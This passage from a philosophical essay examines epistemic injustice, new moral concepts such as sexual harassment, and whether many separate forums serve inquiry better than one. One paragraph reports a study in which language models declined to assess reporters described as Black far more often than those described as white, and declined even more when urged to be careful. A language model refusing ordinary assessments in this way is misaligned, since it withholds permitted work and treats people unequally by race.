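Such a listener may be unable to discover that her ratios are wrong. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) describes how a learner's background beliefs about which sources are reliable can prevent testimony from correcting her. Statisticians deal with this by using hierarchical models, in which the learner also assesses her own judgments of reliability by asking whether a source is consistent, whether its predictions come true and whether other sources agree with it. Agreement is a bad test in this case, because the cleaners are worth hearing precisely when they know something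 that others do not. Predictions are a better test. If the cleaners say that half of them will have quit by spring, and half of them do, the manager has a reason to trust them more. But events seldom prove a doubter wrong about who ought to bear a risk.

### A missing explanation

In the cases so far, the listener has considered the right claim, but in cases of hermeneutical injustice she may not have. For example, a manager might believe everything the cleaners tell him but be able to think of only two explanations for their missed shifts, bad planning and unreliable buses, which he finds equally likely. Each time a cleaner says that her childcare fell through at short notice, he judges this twice as likely if the cleaners plan badly as if the buses are unreliable. After ten such reports, he puts the odds on bad planning at 1,024 to 1.

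The true explanation is that the company has moved the risk of uncertain demand onto its staff. That explanation was never on his list, so the reports could not lead him to think it more likely. He has become almost certain of a false explanation, even though he did not disbelieve anyone.

A more careful manager would set aside some probability for explanations he hadn't thought of. If the explanations he had listed kept predicting badly, that probability would grow, and he would realize that he was missing something. This is a reasonable defense of a long inquiry, since somebody may come up with the right concept given enough time, but asking the cleaners whether they already have it would usually be quicker.

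Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, arranges cases by how widely a person can make an experience understood. At one end, a person cannot make sense of her experience even to herself, as Fricker thinks was true of some women before activists coined the term "sexual harassment". At the other end is Joe, the educated protagonist of Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, who could explain to almost anyone that a religious fanatic is stalking him, but the police have no box for it on their form.

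The cases in between matter most for a forum, because in them a whole community has a concept that outsiders lack. Fricker takes one from Mike and Trevor Phillips's history of Caribbean migration to Britain after the Second World War. White Britons thought in terms of accepting or rejecting the newcomers. The migrants had grown up being told that Britain was their mother country, and many had fought for it. They already saw themselves as British citizens, so they did not think Britain had a choice about accepting them. A survey that asked the migrants how accepted they felt would have collected sincere answers to a question based on the white Britons' view.

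Disbelief makes these gaps worse. Fricker argues that when listeners keep discounting a group's reports and ideas, the group contributes less to the shared stock of concepts, and its members then find it harder to make themselves understood. Davis (2018), in *On Epistemic Appropriation*, observes that concepts tend to develop inside communities first and often reach outsiders late, if at all. An inquiry with a single vocabulary would presumably start from the shared stock, which includes few concepts from groups whose ideas have rarely reached outsiders.

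### Concepts that listeners refuse

Several critics thought that Fricker's original account understated dominant groups' responsibility for the gap. Rebecca Mason argued in *Two Kinds of Unknowing* (2011) that Fricker had mistaken the concepts of dominant groups for those of society as a whole. Marginalized people may understand their own lives well even when nobody else takes up their account. In *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (2012), Gaile Pohlhaus called it *willful hermeneutical ignorance* when dominant groups go on misunderstanding the world even though marginalized people have offered them better concepts.

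Dotson calls the resulting wrong *contributory injustice*, a term she introduced in *A Cautionary Tale* (2012). According to Paciscopi in *Epistemic Injustice and Standpoint Theory*, the refusal keeps marginalized people from helping to shape the concepts that everyone uses. An online glossary's entry on the term quotes an example from Pohlhaus, in which an employer treats maternity leave as a kind of disability leave. He may sincerely want to help, but he has fit the new concern into an old category without reconsidering his assumption that a normal worker does not bear children.

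Fricker replies that her account always left room for groups with concepts of their own. She also thinks that hermeneutical injustice is usually nobody's fault, though a listener who resists a new concept out of self-interest is to blame for resisting it. The two sides are closer than their terminology suggests, but the difference affects whether time helps. People who innocently lack a concept can learn it once somebody explains it, but people who "needed not to know", in Mills's phrase, may resist every explanation. *Resisting Epistemic Oppression* draws on Dotson's later view that some exclusions can be repaired only by starting from outside the concepts a community already has, because those concepts are part of the problem.

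Speakers can have good reasons to hold back too. Fricker quotes the writer Alice Walker, who grew up under segregation in the American South. Walker's parents taught their children that white people were "very stunted" morally, and talked about them as if they were the weather. This was moral knowledge, and explaining it to white neighbors would have been pointless or dangerous. Announcing a global forum would not have changed that. Families like Walker's would need evidence, probably over a long period, that speaking was safe and that somebody was prepared to learn from what they said.

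### Why a larger crowd does not cancel a shared bias

In the toy model of 10 billion people estimating how bad a practice is, averaging removed the private errors but left the shared bias. Independent errors partly offset one another, so their sum typically grows only with the square root of the number of people, while a shared bias is added once for each person.

Real errors usually fall somewhere between these extremes. If the errors of any two people have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, a crowd of *n* people is only as accurate as

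*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As the crowd grows, this number approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of just 0.1, therefore, 10 billion people are worth no more than ten independent judges.

Discussion can make people's errors more or less correlated. Christman (2012), in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, "Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions"*, reports Anderson's worry about a *shared reality bias*, in which people who deal with each other regularly come to see things alike. If managers talk mostly to other managers, another century of discussion could make their errors more alike. Talking with cleaners could reduce the bias if the managers gave some weight to what they heard. If the managers ignored it, the cleaners would keep the advantage of hearing both sides. Wu (2022), in *Epistemic advantage on the margin*, also found this pattern in simulated networks.

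### Better listeners or better institutions?

Fricker's best-known remedy is the virtue of testimonial justice. A listener with this virtue suspects that prejudice has lowered her opinion of a speaker and raises it to compensate. In the example of the three witnesses, she would move her ratio from 1.5 back toward 9. It is hard to know how much to compensate. *Dishonest testimony and the virtue of testimonial justice* uses a simulation to argue that the virtue must also protect people from liars, so a listener who simply believed everyone more would not have it.

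Anderson thinks individual virtue is not enough. In *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions* (2012), she treats epistemic justice as something that social systems can have or lack. Besides shared reality bias, Christman lists two structural causes in Anderson's account. One is unequal access to markers of credibility, such as a good education. A manager who trusts well-educated people may be following a sensible rule, but the rule will count against cleaners who went to bad schools. The other is ethnocentrism, or favoring one's own group. None of these three causes requires the listener to think badly of cleaners. Anderson's main remedy is integration, so that members of different groups learn and work together.

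Small biases also compound across an institution. Suppose a complaint must pass through four offices, each of which forwards 95 percent of complaints from managers and 80 percent of those from cleaners. About 81 percent of the managers' complaints reach the top, but only 41 percent of the cleaners' do, even though nobody in any one office would feel especially prejudiced. A conversation among billions of people would need many layers of selection and summary, so Anderson's approach is more useful there than in a single courtroom.

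Fricker has largely accepted the point, and in 2016 she called for structural remedies alongside individual virtue. Institutions still need some of that virtue, because somebody has to notice that the four offices are a problem.

Medina would probably want more than integration, since a company could promote a few cleaners who then learned to talk exactly like managers. His term *epistemic friction* refers to encounters between perspectives that resist one another. Kim Q. Hall, in a chapter of *The Routledge Handbook of Epistemic Injustice* (2017), describes friction as moving people's own perspective out of the center, so that their understanding of themselves and others can change. This is in tension with an inquiry that aims at lasting consensus. If its organizers measured progress by agreement, they would be tempted to remove the friction that might have corrected them.

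### Can anyone audit credibility?

A skeptic might object that charges of testimonial injustice are too hard to check. To show that a listener gave a witness too little credibility, an auditor has to know how much the witness deserved. Readers of *To Kill a Mockingbird* know that Robinson is telling the truth because the novel makes it plain. A moral dispute may itself be about whether the cleaners' judgment is reliable, and an accuser who blames all disagreement on prejudice can never be proved wrong.

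Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, try to make epistemic injustice measurable by representing each form as a gap between an ideal and an actual condition. They measure testimonial injustice as the gap between a speaker's reliability and the credibility she receives, and smothering as the gap between what she could safely tell an ideal audience and what she tells the real one. They acknowledge that these gaps capture only part of the wrong. The approach also leaves the skeptic's problem unsolved, since someone still has to supply the ideal value.

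Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, avoid this problem with a game in which the ideal value is known. Someone draws a chip from one of two urns containing different shares of red and blue chips and reports its color. A language model hears the report and must decide how far to trust it. Bayes' rule determines exactly how much the report should count at any level of reliability. The researchers change only the description of the person reporting.

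In the configuration with the widest gap, the model declined to assess reporters described as Black in 46 percent of sessions, compared with 9 percent for those described as white. Declining meant treating the reporter as someone who is right half the time, which gives the report a likelihood ratio of 1. When models did assess the reporters, they rated those described as Black slightly more reliable. An auditor who looked only at those sessions would have missed the loss. Someone auditing a human forum could make the same mistake by studying only how listeners rated the testimony they considered.

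In a repeated version, the models learned after each of twelve rounds whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the gap in trust between reporters described as Black and those described as white, with identical records, had fallen below 0.02 in four of the five configurations tested. Telling models to be careful had instead made them decline more often. People may not respond as language models do, but the result supports giving listeners feedback rather than only urging them to be fair.

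A moral forum doesn't get to see the right answer at the end of a discussion. It could still check the factual parts of what people say, such as how often shifts change or how many cleaners quit, and keep a record of whom it had wrongly doubted. This would expose a manager who refuses to believe that the schedule makes cleaners miss school pickups, but it would not help if the manager believes it and thinks it doesn't much matter.

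## Where do new moral concepts come from?

A manager can believe everything the cleaners say about missed school pickups and still have no name for what is wrong with the schedule. Sometimes the cleaners have no name for it either. In several well-documented cases, people in the cleaners' position found a name by comparing their experiences, often out of earshot of the people they were discussing. Feminists of the late 1960s made this a deliberate method, called consciousness-raising.

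### Going around the room

The method developed in New York Radical Women, one of the first women's liberation groups in the United States. In *Consciousness-Raising*, Kathie Sarachild recalls a meeting at which another member, Ann Forer, listed the false ways women had to act to be attractive, such as playing dumb or going without their glasses. Sarachild had already read and thought a lot about women's oppression, but she had not noticed this. At the next meeting, somebody proposed studying the literature on biological differences between the sexes. Sarachild objected that for every study they quoted, their opponents would quote another. The group decided that members would read what they liked but test the books against their own lives.

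Sarachild presented an outline of the method at a conference near Chicago in November 1968. Put together from the outline, Sarachild, in *A Program for Feminist Consciousness-Raising*, and her later account, a session went roughly like this:

1. The group takes a topic, such as jobs or motherhood, and a question about it.
2. Each woman answers from her own experience, including how she felt at the time and how she feels now.
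3. The others cross-examine her.
4. Together they look for a common root, even where women have had opposite feelings and experiences.
5. They propose a generalization, check it against what they have heard, and consider what to do about it.

Sarachild insisted that consciousness-raising was research rather than therapy. Groups heard from everyone so that they would have more experience to draw on. She disliked later rulebooks that banned interruptions and generalizations, because the aim was to produce truer generalizations.

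Men could not attend. The outline lists what a woman might fear if word got out, including losing her job, her partner or her reputation, and tells the group to make it relatively safe to speak. The women also didn't have to act on what they said. Sarachild thought that if they expected to have to, they would keep quiet about anything they weren't ready to act on.

The method has two weaknesses. The outline lists ways to resist consciousness, including self-blame, excusing the oppressor and believing that one has found an adequate personal solution. Some women surely do these things, but a group with such a list can treat a member's disagreement as resistance instead of answering it. The founders also assumed that most women were like themselves, and Black feminists would soon show how much they had overlooked.

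### Carmita Wood and the naming of sexual harassment

In the fall of 1974, Lin Farley, a former Associated Press reporter, was teaching a course on women and work at Cornell University. There was little to read on the subject, so the class turned to consciousness-raising. Farley soon found that every woman in the room had quit or been fired at least once because of how men behaved toward her (Baker 2005, *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement*).

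Carmita Wood came to Farley's office for help. She was 44, had four children and had worked as an administrative assistant to a Cornell professor. In Vanello's account, which is taken from Fricker, the professor would brush against her breasts while reaching for papers. The strain of fending him off made her physically ill, and she resigned. New York State refused her unemployment benefits.

Farley and two colleagues, Susan Meyer and Karen Sauvigné, met with Wood and others to plan a campaign. They needed a name for the problem and considered "coercion" and "intimidation" before settling on "sexual harassment", as Farley later recalled in an article by Blakemore for History.com. *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation*, a press release dated April 3, 1975 (Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné, 1975), contains one of the earliest known printed uses of the phrase. It announced a new group, Working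 Women United, and a public "speak-out".

On May 4, 275 women came to a speak-out at a community center. According to the transcript, Working Women United's *Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975), the organizers kept the press out, turned off the tape recorder for anyone at the open microphone who asked, and told the audience not to comment on or challenge what a speaker said. This last rule departs from Sarachild's outline, which included cross-examination. It probably made speaking easier, but it also made the speak-out better at collecting testimony than at testing it.

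One speaker, Lou Edelman, had told her company's personnel office that her boss groped her. The office threatened to sue her for slander or libel if she repeated it, so she would not name her employer even in that room. Kate Harps, a secretary, had at first thought that the subject was too private to discuss and that the problem was her own fault. Listening to the others, she was beginning to feel that the problem was "the way it's set up", not her.

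Comparison can do this when private reflection can't because it gives a woman evidence she couldn't get by thinking harder about her own case. Suppose she would expect one in ten other women to have a similar story if she were to blame, and half of them if the trouble lay in how workplaces are run. Each classmate with such a story then multiplies the odds on the second explanation by five, and five classmates multiply them by 3,125.

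The calculation works only if the classmates came for a reason unrelated to harassment. Women who attend a speak-out on harassment will mostly have stories to tell even if harassment is rare. Farley's students had signed up for a course on work, so their agreement was better evidence than the stories told at the crowded speak-out. The group's first survey had the same problem, because some of its respondents were women attending the speak-out. Nemy reported in *Women Begin to Speak Out Against Sexual Harassment at Work* (*New York Times*, August 1975) that more than 70 percent of the 185 respondents had experienced harassment.

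### From the word to the Supreme Court

Women began suing over sexual harassment before the term existed. Between August 1974 and November 1976, six federal district courts ruled on claims by women who said they had suffered for refusing their bosses' advances, and Baker reports that all but one held that this was not sex discrimination. Three of the six plaintiffs were Black. Two of those three, Paulette Barnes and Diane Williams, worked at federal agencies that dealt with race discrimination, and they knew the law that might apply. Williams was the first to win, in April 1976, and an appeals court ruled for Barnes in July 1977.

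Catharine MacKinnon, often credited with inventing the legal claim, had answered a letter that Sauvigné sent out in 1975 to find others working on the problem. Employers had argued that a boss's advances came from personal attraction, which the law should not regulate. In her 1979 book, *Sexual Harassment of Working Women*, MacKinnon replied that harassment exploits women's inferior position at work and helps keep them in it, so it is done to women as a group. Lynn Wehrli, an activist in Massachusetts, had developed a similar theory in a 1976 master's thesis. Women in mines and on construction sites added another element, because their harassers were often coworkers who wanted them gone and had no promotion to trade for sex.

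The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law, covered both kinds of case in its guidelines. Baker dates these to 1981, but the U.S. Supreme Court dates them to 1980 in *Meritor Savings Bank, FSB v. Vinson et al* (1986), citing that year's official register. Mechelle Vinson, a Black bank employee, testified that her manager had pressured her into sex 40 or 50 times and raped her on several occasions. He denied it all, and the Court did not decide who was telling the truth. It held unanimously that a hostile working environment could count as sex discrimination even if the victim lost no money. It also held that the test was whether she had welcomed the advances, since a frightened employee may submit "voluntarily". MacKinnon worked on Vinson's brief, and Patricia Barry argued the case.

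The bank had pointed out that Vinson never used its complaints procedure, which apparently required her to complain first to her supervisor, the man she was accusing.

### Did Wood lack a concept or an audience?

Fricker uses Wood's case as a leading example of hermeneutical injustice. She quotes a memoir by Susan Brownmiller, in which Wood could tell the benefits investigator only that her reasons for leaving were personal. Farley and her colleagues attributed that word to the state, which had ruled her reasons "personal" and "non-compelling". Both accounts may be true, but the first suggests that Wood couldn't explain herself, while the second suggests that an official had heard enough to judge her reasons and didn't think they counted.

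Wood's own statement in the press release is articulate. She said that women had no moral or legal reason to put up with such behavior, and that pinching and leering were as intolerable at work as poor lighting or insufficient ventilation. Her comparison is a moral argument that employers have to fix conditions that make a workplace unfit, and that pinching and leering are among them. She said it after joining the group, so it does not prove that she could have put it that way months earlier. Still, she had already resigned, claimed benefits and gone looking for help.

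The early lawsuits are stronger evidence that a missing term was not the main obstacle. The plaintiffs explained to judges why losing a job for refusing a boss's sexual advances was discrimination, and most of the judges called it a personal matter. Introducing the term did not win people over either. At the factory where Denise Rush was a union committeewoman, men who had just seen the leaflets shouted "That's sexual harassment!" at one another all day and laughed.

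Harps, however, had not fully understood what was happening to her. She knew that her boss's behavior made her miserable, but not that it was common or that it was part of her working conditions. A shared concept helped her a great deal. It would have helped the judges much less, because they needed a reason to change their minds about what the law protects. A forum that treats every such failure as a gap in vocabulary will define new terms but change little.

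### Three more concepts

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term *intersectionality* in her 1989 article "Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex". One of her main examples was *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, a 1976 case brought by five Black women. General Motors had hired no Black women at the plant before 1964, and when it later laid off workers by seniority, every Black woman hired after 1970 lost her job. The court saw no sex discrimination because the company had hired white women before 1964. It told the plaintiffs to pursue their race claim alongside another lawsuit and refused to let them combine the two claims. By considering race and sex separately, the court missed a pattern that was obvious to the women who had lost their jobs. Black feminists had been developing the underlying idea for years before Crenshaw's article, and in 1977 the Combahee River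 Collective described systems of oppression as interlocking.

The social model of disability grew out of a letter to *The Guardian* in 1972. Its writer, Paul Hunt, had lived in a residential home for disabled people and proposed a group that would put forward residents' own views. The letter led to the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, which gave only disabled people full membership and whose members debated by confidential circular. By 1976 the Union had published its central claim, that people have impairments but society disables them by shutting them out. On this view, when stairs keep someone out of a building, the problem is the building. Mike Oliver, a disabled academic, named this the social model in 1983.

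*Neurodiversity*, the idea that differences such as autism are part of normal human variation, came out of online discussion among autistic people in the 1990s. Writers long credited the idea to the Australian sociologist Judy Singer, who used the word in a 1998 thesis. In 2024 Monique Botha and colleagues published a correction in the journal *Autism*. They argued that autistic people had developed the concept collectively, and traced talk of "neurological diversity" to a mailing list in 1996.

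| Concept | How the people affected made contact | Distance from those with power over them | Route to a wider public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual harassment | A class, then a speak-out | No men in the early feminist groups; no press at the speak-out | Newspapers, lawsuits, federal guidelines |
| Intersectionality | Black feminist groups; lawsuits | Retreats and meetings, but Crenshaw published openly | Law journals and universities |
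| Social model of disability | A letter to a newspaper, then circulars | Confidential circulars; only disabled people were full members | Academic work, then a 2006 UN convention |
| Neurodiversity | Mailing lists | Lists run by autistic people, apart from those that parents dominated | Journalism, academic work and advocacy |

In all four cases, people also had to be free to use a term that no authority had approved. Privacy mattered most where the people in charge could punish someone for speaking, as Edelman's employer could, and least for a law professor writing about published court decisions.

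The internet has made contact between people with similar experiences much easier. *Surfacing and Applying Meaning* (Chen, Chang et al., 2026) describes earlier research on a bisexual forum on Reddit, whose members made up terms, jokes and memes to explain lives that both straight and gay people tended to misread. But if a platform's algorithm shows everyone a different feed, users may never discover that others have had the same experience.

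Chen and colleagues interviewed ten LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan and worked with eight workshop participants to build a chatbot that retrieved relevant ideas and stories when someone ran into hostile posts. The eleven people who tried it found that it helped them reinterpret what they read. The study is small, and the chatbot addresses only part of the problem. Farley's students had to make a concept, whereas the chatbot helps people find and use concepts that a community already has. Taiwan's asexual community, for instance, has published many explanations of itself but gained little acceptance.

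### Bad concepts and how to catch them

These are all successes, chosen because the concepts lasted. Nobody has counted the groups that met for years and named nothing useful, and some groups have produced concepts that do harm. In the 1990s a Canadian student known as Alana started a website for lonely people of both sexes who described themselves as involuntarily celibate, which her project shortened to "incel". Later forums of men took over the word and built a theory, the "black pill", according to which looks fixed at birth doom some men to rejection and women are to blame. These men had contact with each other, privacy and the freedom to use terms nobody had approved, and they compared bitter experiences and found a common root. Sarachild's steps, followed without outsiders or serious cross-examination, could have produced the same theory.

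Official forums develop concepts too. In 1971 a federal appeals court held in *Rogers v. EEOC* that a Hispanic employee could sue over an offensive working environment created by her employer's discrimination against Hispanic clients. The Supreme Court relied on that idea in *Meritor*, so part of the concept of sexual harassment came from judges. The appeals court that decided *Rogers* also recognized in 1980 that an employer could discriminate against Black women in particular, nine years before Crenshaw's article. In both cases, though, someone affected had to bring a complaint first. This history suggests that a central forum can develop new concepts but depends on people outside it for much of the material.

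Some implications of a new concept can be tested in ordinary ways. Wylie (2012), in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, lists other terms that women coined in this period, such as "micro-inequities" for small slights that add up and "the second shift" for housework after paid work. Researchers later looked for these patterns in national databases and career histories, and in many cases found them. Feminist anthropologists also proposed "woman the gatherer" to replace the theory that men's hunting drove human evolution, but within a decade they had concluded that it was just as lopsided.

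Criticism from within the group catches other mistakes, so groups that punish it lose one of their best checks. Freada Klein, who had cofounded an organization against sexual harassment in Massachusetts, attacked Farley's 1978 book for blaming patriarchy alone and leaving out class and race. The disabled writer Liz Crow argued in the 1990s that the social model of disability did not adequately account for pain and fatigue, which remain even where buildings are accessible.

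It can also be unclear what a new concept covers. At the speak-out, Susan Madar argued that employers who passed her over for prettier women were harassing her too. The federal guidelines covered unwelcome sexual conduct, which leaves out much of what she described, and the Supreme Court required that conduct to be severe or pervasive. Madar had identified a real unfairness, but it is reasonable to doubt that the word "harassment" should cover both that unfairness and unwelcome sexual conduct.

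Surveys can establish how common a practice is, but they don't settle whether it is wrong. That question requires arguments like Wood's comparison with bad ventilation, which people can examine even if they have never had a boss like hers. The black pill is wrong about the facts, and its moral complaint also fails because a woman who turns a man down has not denied him anything she owed him.

Testing takes time, so a forum that admitted only tested concepts would have rejected the concept of sexual harassment in 1975. Farley told the women at the speak-out that there was no hard data on sexual harassment because nobody had ever collected any, and she asked them to fill in a questionnaire before they left.

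## Is one public forum better than many separate ones?

The women in Farley's course met without their bosses, worked out what was wrong with their jobs, and then took the idea to newspapers and courts. A civilization-wide inquiry could instead try to bring everyone into one conversation, on the theory that a good argument should be able to persuade anybody. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas wrote the most influential account of such a conversation, and its most influential critic is the American philosopher Nancy Fraser.

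### Habermas's public sphere

In *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962), Habermas described a kind of discussion that arose in early modern Europe as a counterweight to absolute monarchs. Private citizens, mostly middle-class men, met to discuss matters of public concern. They demanded to know what the state was doing, and later won free speech, a free press and parliaments. In principle anyone could join. Participants were supposed to set aside differences of rank and their private interests, and reason as equals until they agreed on the common good.

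Habermas knew that most people could not take part in the public sphere. He also thought that it declined once they could, because class conflict split it into competing interest groups and public relations replaced much of the argument. Ord's open conversation, with its lasting consensus, is close to Habermas's ideal.

Fraser (1990), in *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, keeps the idea of a public sphere but rejects four assumptions behind Habermas's version.

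People can't set status aside just by agreeing to act as equals. Fraser cites the historian Joan Landes on revolutionary France, where republicans cultivated an austere style of speech that they considered rational and manly, in deliberate contrast to that of the salons, where women had a larger role. A woman who hadn't mastered the republican style was at a disadvantage even if nobody mentioned her sex. Fraser would have participants discuss their inequalities openly, and she thinks they can deliberate as true peers only in a society without systematic domination. Material abundance, one of MacAskill's conditions for viatopia, would not guarantee such a society, because some people could still have power over others even if everyone were rich.

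Fraser disputes the assumption that one public is better than many. If powerful people dominate the only forum, she argues, everyone else has to work out what they need under supervision, and they will argue for it less well. According to the historians she draws on, there had never been only one public. Nineteenth-century North American women who could not vote ran their own charities and moral reform societies, and some joined street protests. Middle-class men also had their own clubs and associations, where they learned to see themselves as fit to govern.

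Fraser calls the alternative forums *subaltern counterpublics*. Her main example is the American feminist movement of the late twentieth century, with its journals, bookstores, research centers and festivals. Counterpublics let people withdraw and regroup, and they also serve as training grounds for agitation aimed at wider publics. People need the first function to develop their ideas before arguing in public, and the second to get those ideas heard outside the group. She admits that some counterpublics are anti-democratic, and that even well-meaning ones exclude people informally.

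Fraser argues that even an equal society would need many publics if it had many cultures, because every forum has its own style and no style is neutral. It would also need at least one forum where people from different cultures could settle matters that affect them all. If she is right, abolishing domination first would not be enough to let the long reflection proceed as a single conversation, as a proponent might hope. Her case for many publics is weaker in an equal society than in an unequal one, because a clash of styles can distort what people say but gives no reason to expect that the errors will always favor the same group.

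Fraser rejects the assumption that private matters should stay out of public debate, and concludes that no topic should be off limits in advance. Most people once regarded domestic violence as a private matter involving a small number of couples. Feminists developed a different view in their own counterpublic and eventually made domestic violence a public concern. Employers can similarly describe a cleaning schedule as a management decision. Fraser also cites the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who argues that banning talk of self-interest makes it harder for weaker parties to notice that the "we" under discussion does not include them. An inquiry into the best future for humanity would be prone to this mistake, since its topic already assumes such a "we".

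Fraser questions the assumption that the public should be separate from the state. She distinguishes weak publics, which only form opinions, from strong publics such as parliaments, which also make binding decisions. She wants both, but says she does not know how best to make strong publics accountable to weak ones.

### Calm voices and general reasons

A forum open to every topic can still restrict how people speak. According to Scudder (2015), the political theorists Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders both argued that admitting only rational argument favors people who already have power, including white men, over people who rely on emotional speech or rhetoric. Sanders (1997) acknowledges that opposing deliberation "seems irrational", since deliberation promises to resolve conflicts by giving reasons, but she worries that listeners recognize some people's reasons more readily than others'.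 For example, a manager who says that flexible staffing reduces costs by 8 percent sounds reasonable. A cleaner whose voice shakes as she describes how her son waited alone outside his school may sound as if she has lost control of herself, even though her reason is just as good.

Sanders proposed testimony as an alternative, in which people tell their own stories without having to frame them as proposals for the common good. Young, in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), kept argument but added greeting, rhetoric and narrative. But demagogues are good at rhetoric, and men on black pill forums can give testimony too. The political theorist John Dryzek sensibly suggests that a forum should admit any kind of communication that doesn't coerce people and that connects the particular case to something more general. The cleaner's story passes this test because other parents on the same schedule face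 the same risk.

### Many forums that feed a common one

Habermas came to accept much of this criticism. In 1992 he acknowledged that he had neglected the competing publics of ordinary people, and that the exclusion of women had shaped the public sphere from the start. In *Between Facts and Norms*, published in German the same year, he described two tracks of democratic politics. A loose network of overlapping publics notices problems and argues about them, while parliaments and courts make the decisions. New concerns often start at the edges of the network and move inward.

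Other theorists developed this into the idea of a *deliberative system*, in which no single forum has to do everything well. A one-sided meeting of activists may deliberate poorly but still improve the system by producing an argument that others have missed. According to an essay in *Feminism, Capitalism, and Critique*, all four of Fraser's departures from Habermas are now established in deliberative theory.

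A proponent of the long reflection should probably reply that separate forums can feed into a common one, and the messy, informal process that Ord wants already resembles such a system. But this moves the difficulty to the connections between forums, because a complaint that has to pass through four slightly biased offices can get lost whether they belong to one organization or four. Many forums help only if marginalized people have more than one route to the common one, or if the people who control the routes do not share the same prejudices.

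### When hearing less helps a group learn

Philosophers of science have another argument for limiting communication, which does not depend on anyone being oppressed. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman imagines four medical researchers choosing between a well-understood old treatment and a new one that is in fact better. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. Each tests the treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two test the new one. Each of those two gets a mildly disappointing result, which is 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment is worse than if it is better.

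If all four share what they know, their estimates fall to about 18, 30, 32 and 46 percent, and nobody tests the new treatment again. They can't learn anything about it from work on the old treatment, so they never discover their mistake. The probability of two such unlucky results is 16 percent. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's result, her estimate would have fallen only to about 56 percent, and she would have kept testing the new treatment.

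Zollman then simulated small networks of such agents. In each round, every agent tries the option she thinks is better, sees her own results and those of the agents she is connected to, and updates by Bayes' rule. The simulation ends when everyone has given up on the better option or everyone is almost certain it is better. Agents arranged in a circle, who heard only from their two neighbors, found the better option more often than agents who all heard from one another, but took much longer. A run of misleading results reached only an agent's neighbors, so somebody usually kept testing the better option. Philosophers now call this the Zollman effect.

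The effect is fragile. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017) points out that Zollman's two options succeeded 50 and 50.1 percent of the time, which makes them very hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and her coauthors reran the simulations with ten agents who each made 1,000 trials per round. When the better option succeeded 51 percent of the time, the circle's advantage was less than two percentage points, and at 52.5 percent it disappeared. The circle also helps larger groups less. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected network got the right answer 99.12 percent of the time and the circle 100 percent, but the circle took an average of 1,977 rounds instead of 20. Rosenstock and her coauthors would rather encourage some people to keep testing unpopular options, or demand more data before anyone settles a question,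 than have people ignore good evidence.

Large groups do well in these simulations because each agent contributes independent data, so the simulations may not rule out the effect in a forum of billions if people's errors are correlated. Even slightly correlated errors can make billions of people no more informative than ten independent judges, about the group size at which Zollman found a benefit. This comparison is only suggestive, since neither set of simulations included correlated errors. Slow learning is also less of a problem for an inquiry that plans to take 10,000 years, though not for people who suffer a wrong in the meantime.

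The bigger difference between the model and moral inquiry is that the model's agents can count their successes. A society that tries a new way of raising children can observe how healthy the children are, but no result will show that the arrangement was unjust. The model best fits the experiments in living that MacAskill wants societies to try, because if everyone abandons a way of life early, there is no further evidence about it.

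Experiments with people give the general idea some support. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reviews several in which groups searched for the best solution to a problem. Limiting information sometimes helped by keeping their searches diverse. He also warns that keeping people apart slows consensus and can polarize a community.

The same review describes how taking turns can waste evidence. Suppose each person draws three marbles from a bag and announces whether she thinks it contains more red or more blue. The fourth person draws two blue and one red, but the three people before her have all said red. The first person must have drawn at least two red marbles, which already cancels or outweighs the fourth person's draw. The fourth person reasonably says red, and nobody after her learns that she drew mostly blue. If ten managers spoke before a cleaner in a forum, her evidence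 could be lost this way even if nobody was prejudiced. Asking the cleaners to record their judgments before anyone else speaks would prevent this.

### Learning from people who ignore you

In Zollman's simulations, any two connected agents learn from each other. *Those Who Know Better* (Wu 2023) makes the learning one-sided. Members of a dominant group update only on their own group's results, while members of a marginalized group update on everyone's. The two groups are otherwise identical.

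The marginalized group finds the better option more often and faster than the dominant group. It usually finds the better option more often even than a community in which everyone listens to everyone. The population as a whole finds it less often and more slowly than that community.

For example, suppose the most optimistic of Zollman's researchers ignores the colleague who is also testing the new treatment. Her estimate stays at 56 percent and she keeps testing. The colleague takes both disappointing results into account, so her estimate drops to 32 percent and she stops testing. But she still hears about later results, and two encouraging ones of the same strength would raise her estimate to 51 percent. She would then resume testing, and from then on she would learn from two sets of experiments while the optimist learned from one.

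Some of Wu's simulations end in permanent disagreement, with the marginalized group right and the dominant group wrong. The dominant group has stopped testing the better option and ignores the people still testing it, so further rounds don't change the outcome. These cases illustrate, on a small scale, the claim that more time alone does not repair what a forum loses. When the dominant group discounts the evidence instead of ignoring it, the two groups always end up agreeing. If they both find the right answer, the marginalized group finds it sooner. Extra time therefore has some value if the dominant group gives the evidence even a little weight.

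Wu's networks contain between 3 and 18 agents in two groups. All agents face the same problem, so the model leaves out any special experience that marginalized people have. The marginalized group's advantage over a community where everyone listens is not reliable on easy problems, which agents settle within about three rounds. If agents connect mainly with their own group, the marginalized group still finds the truth more often than the dominant group but can take longer. Wu also argues that a community should not ignore some of its members to get these benefits, because that would be unjust and the community as a whole would learn less.

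The model gives only qualified support to separate forums, because the marginalized group's advantage, like the cleaners' over their managers, depends on hearing both sides. A counterpublic that stopped following outside debates would give up that advantage. Too much contact within a group may also be harmful. In the simulations in *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026), when agents talked mostly to others like themselves, moderate communication still produced large gains, but exchanging large amounts of information hurt the agents who most needed accurate information.

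### Do separate groups become more extreme?

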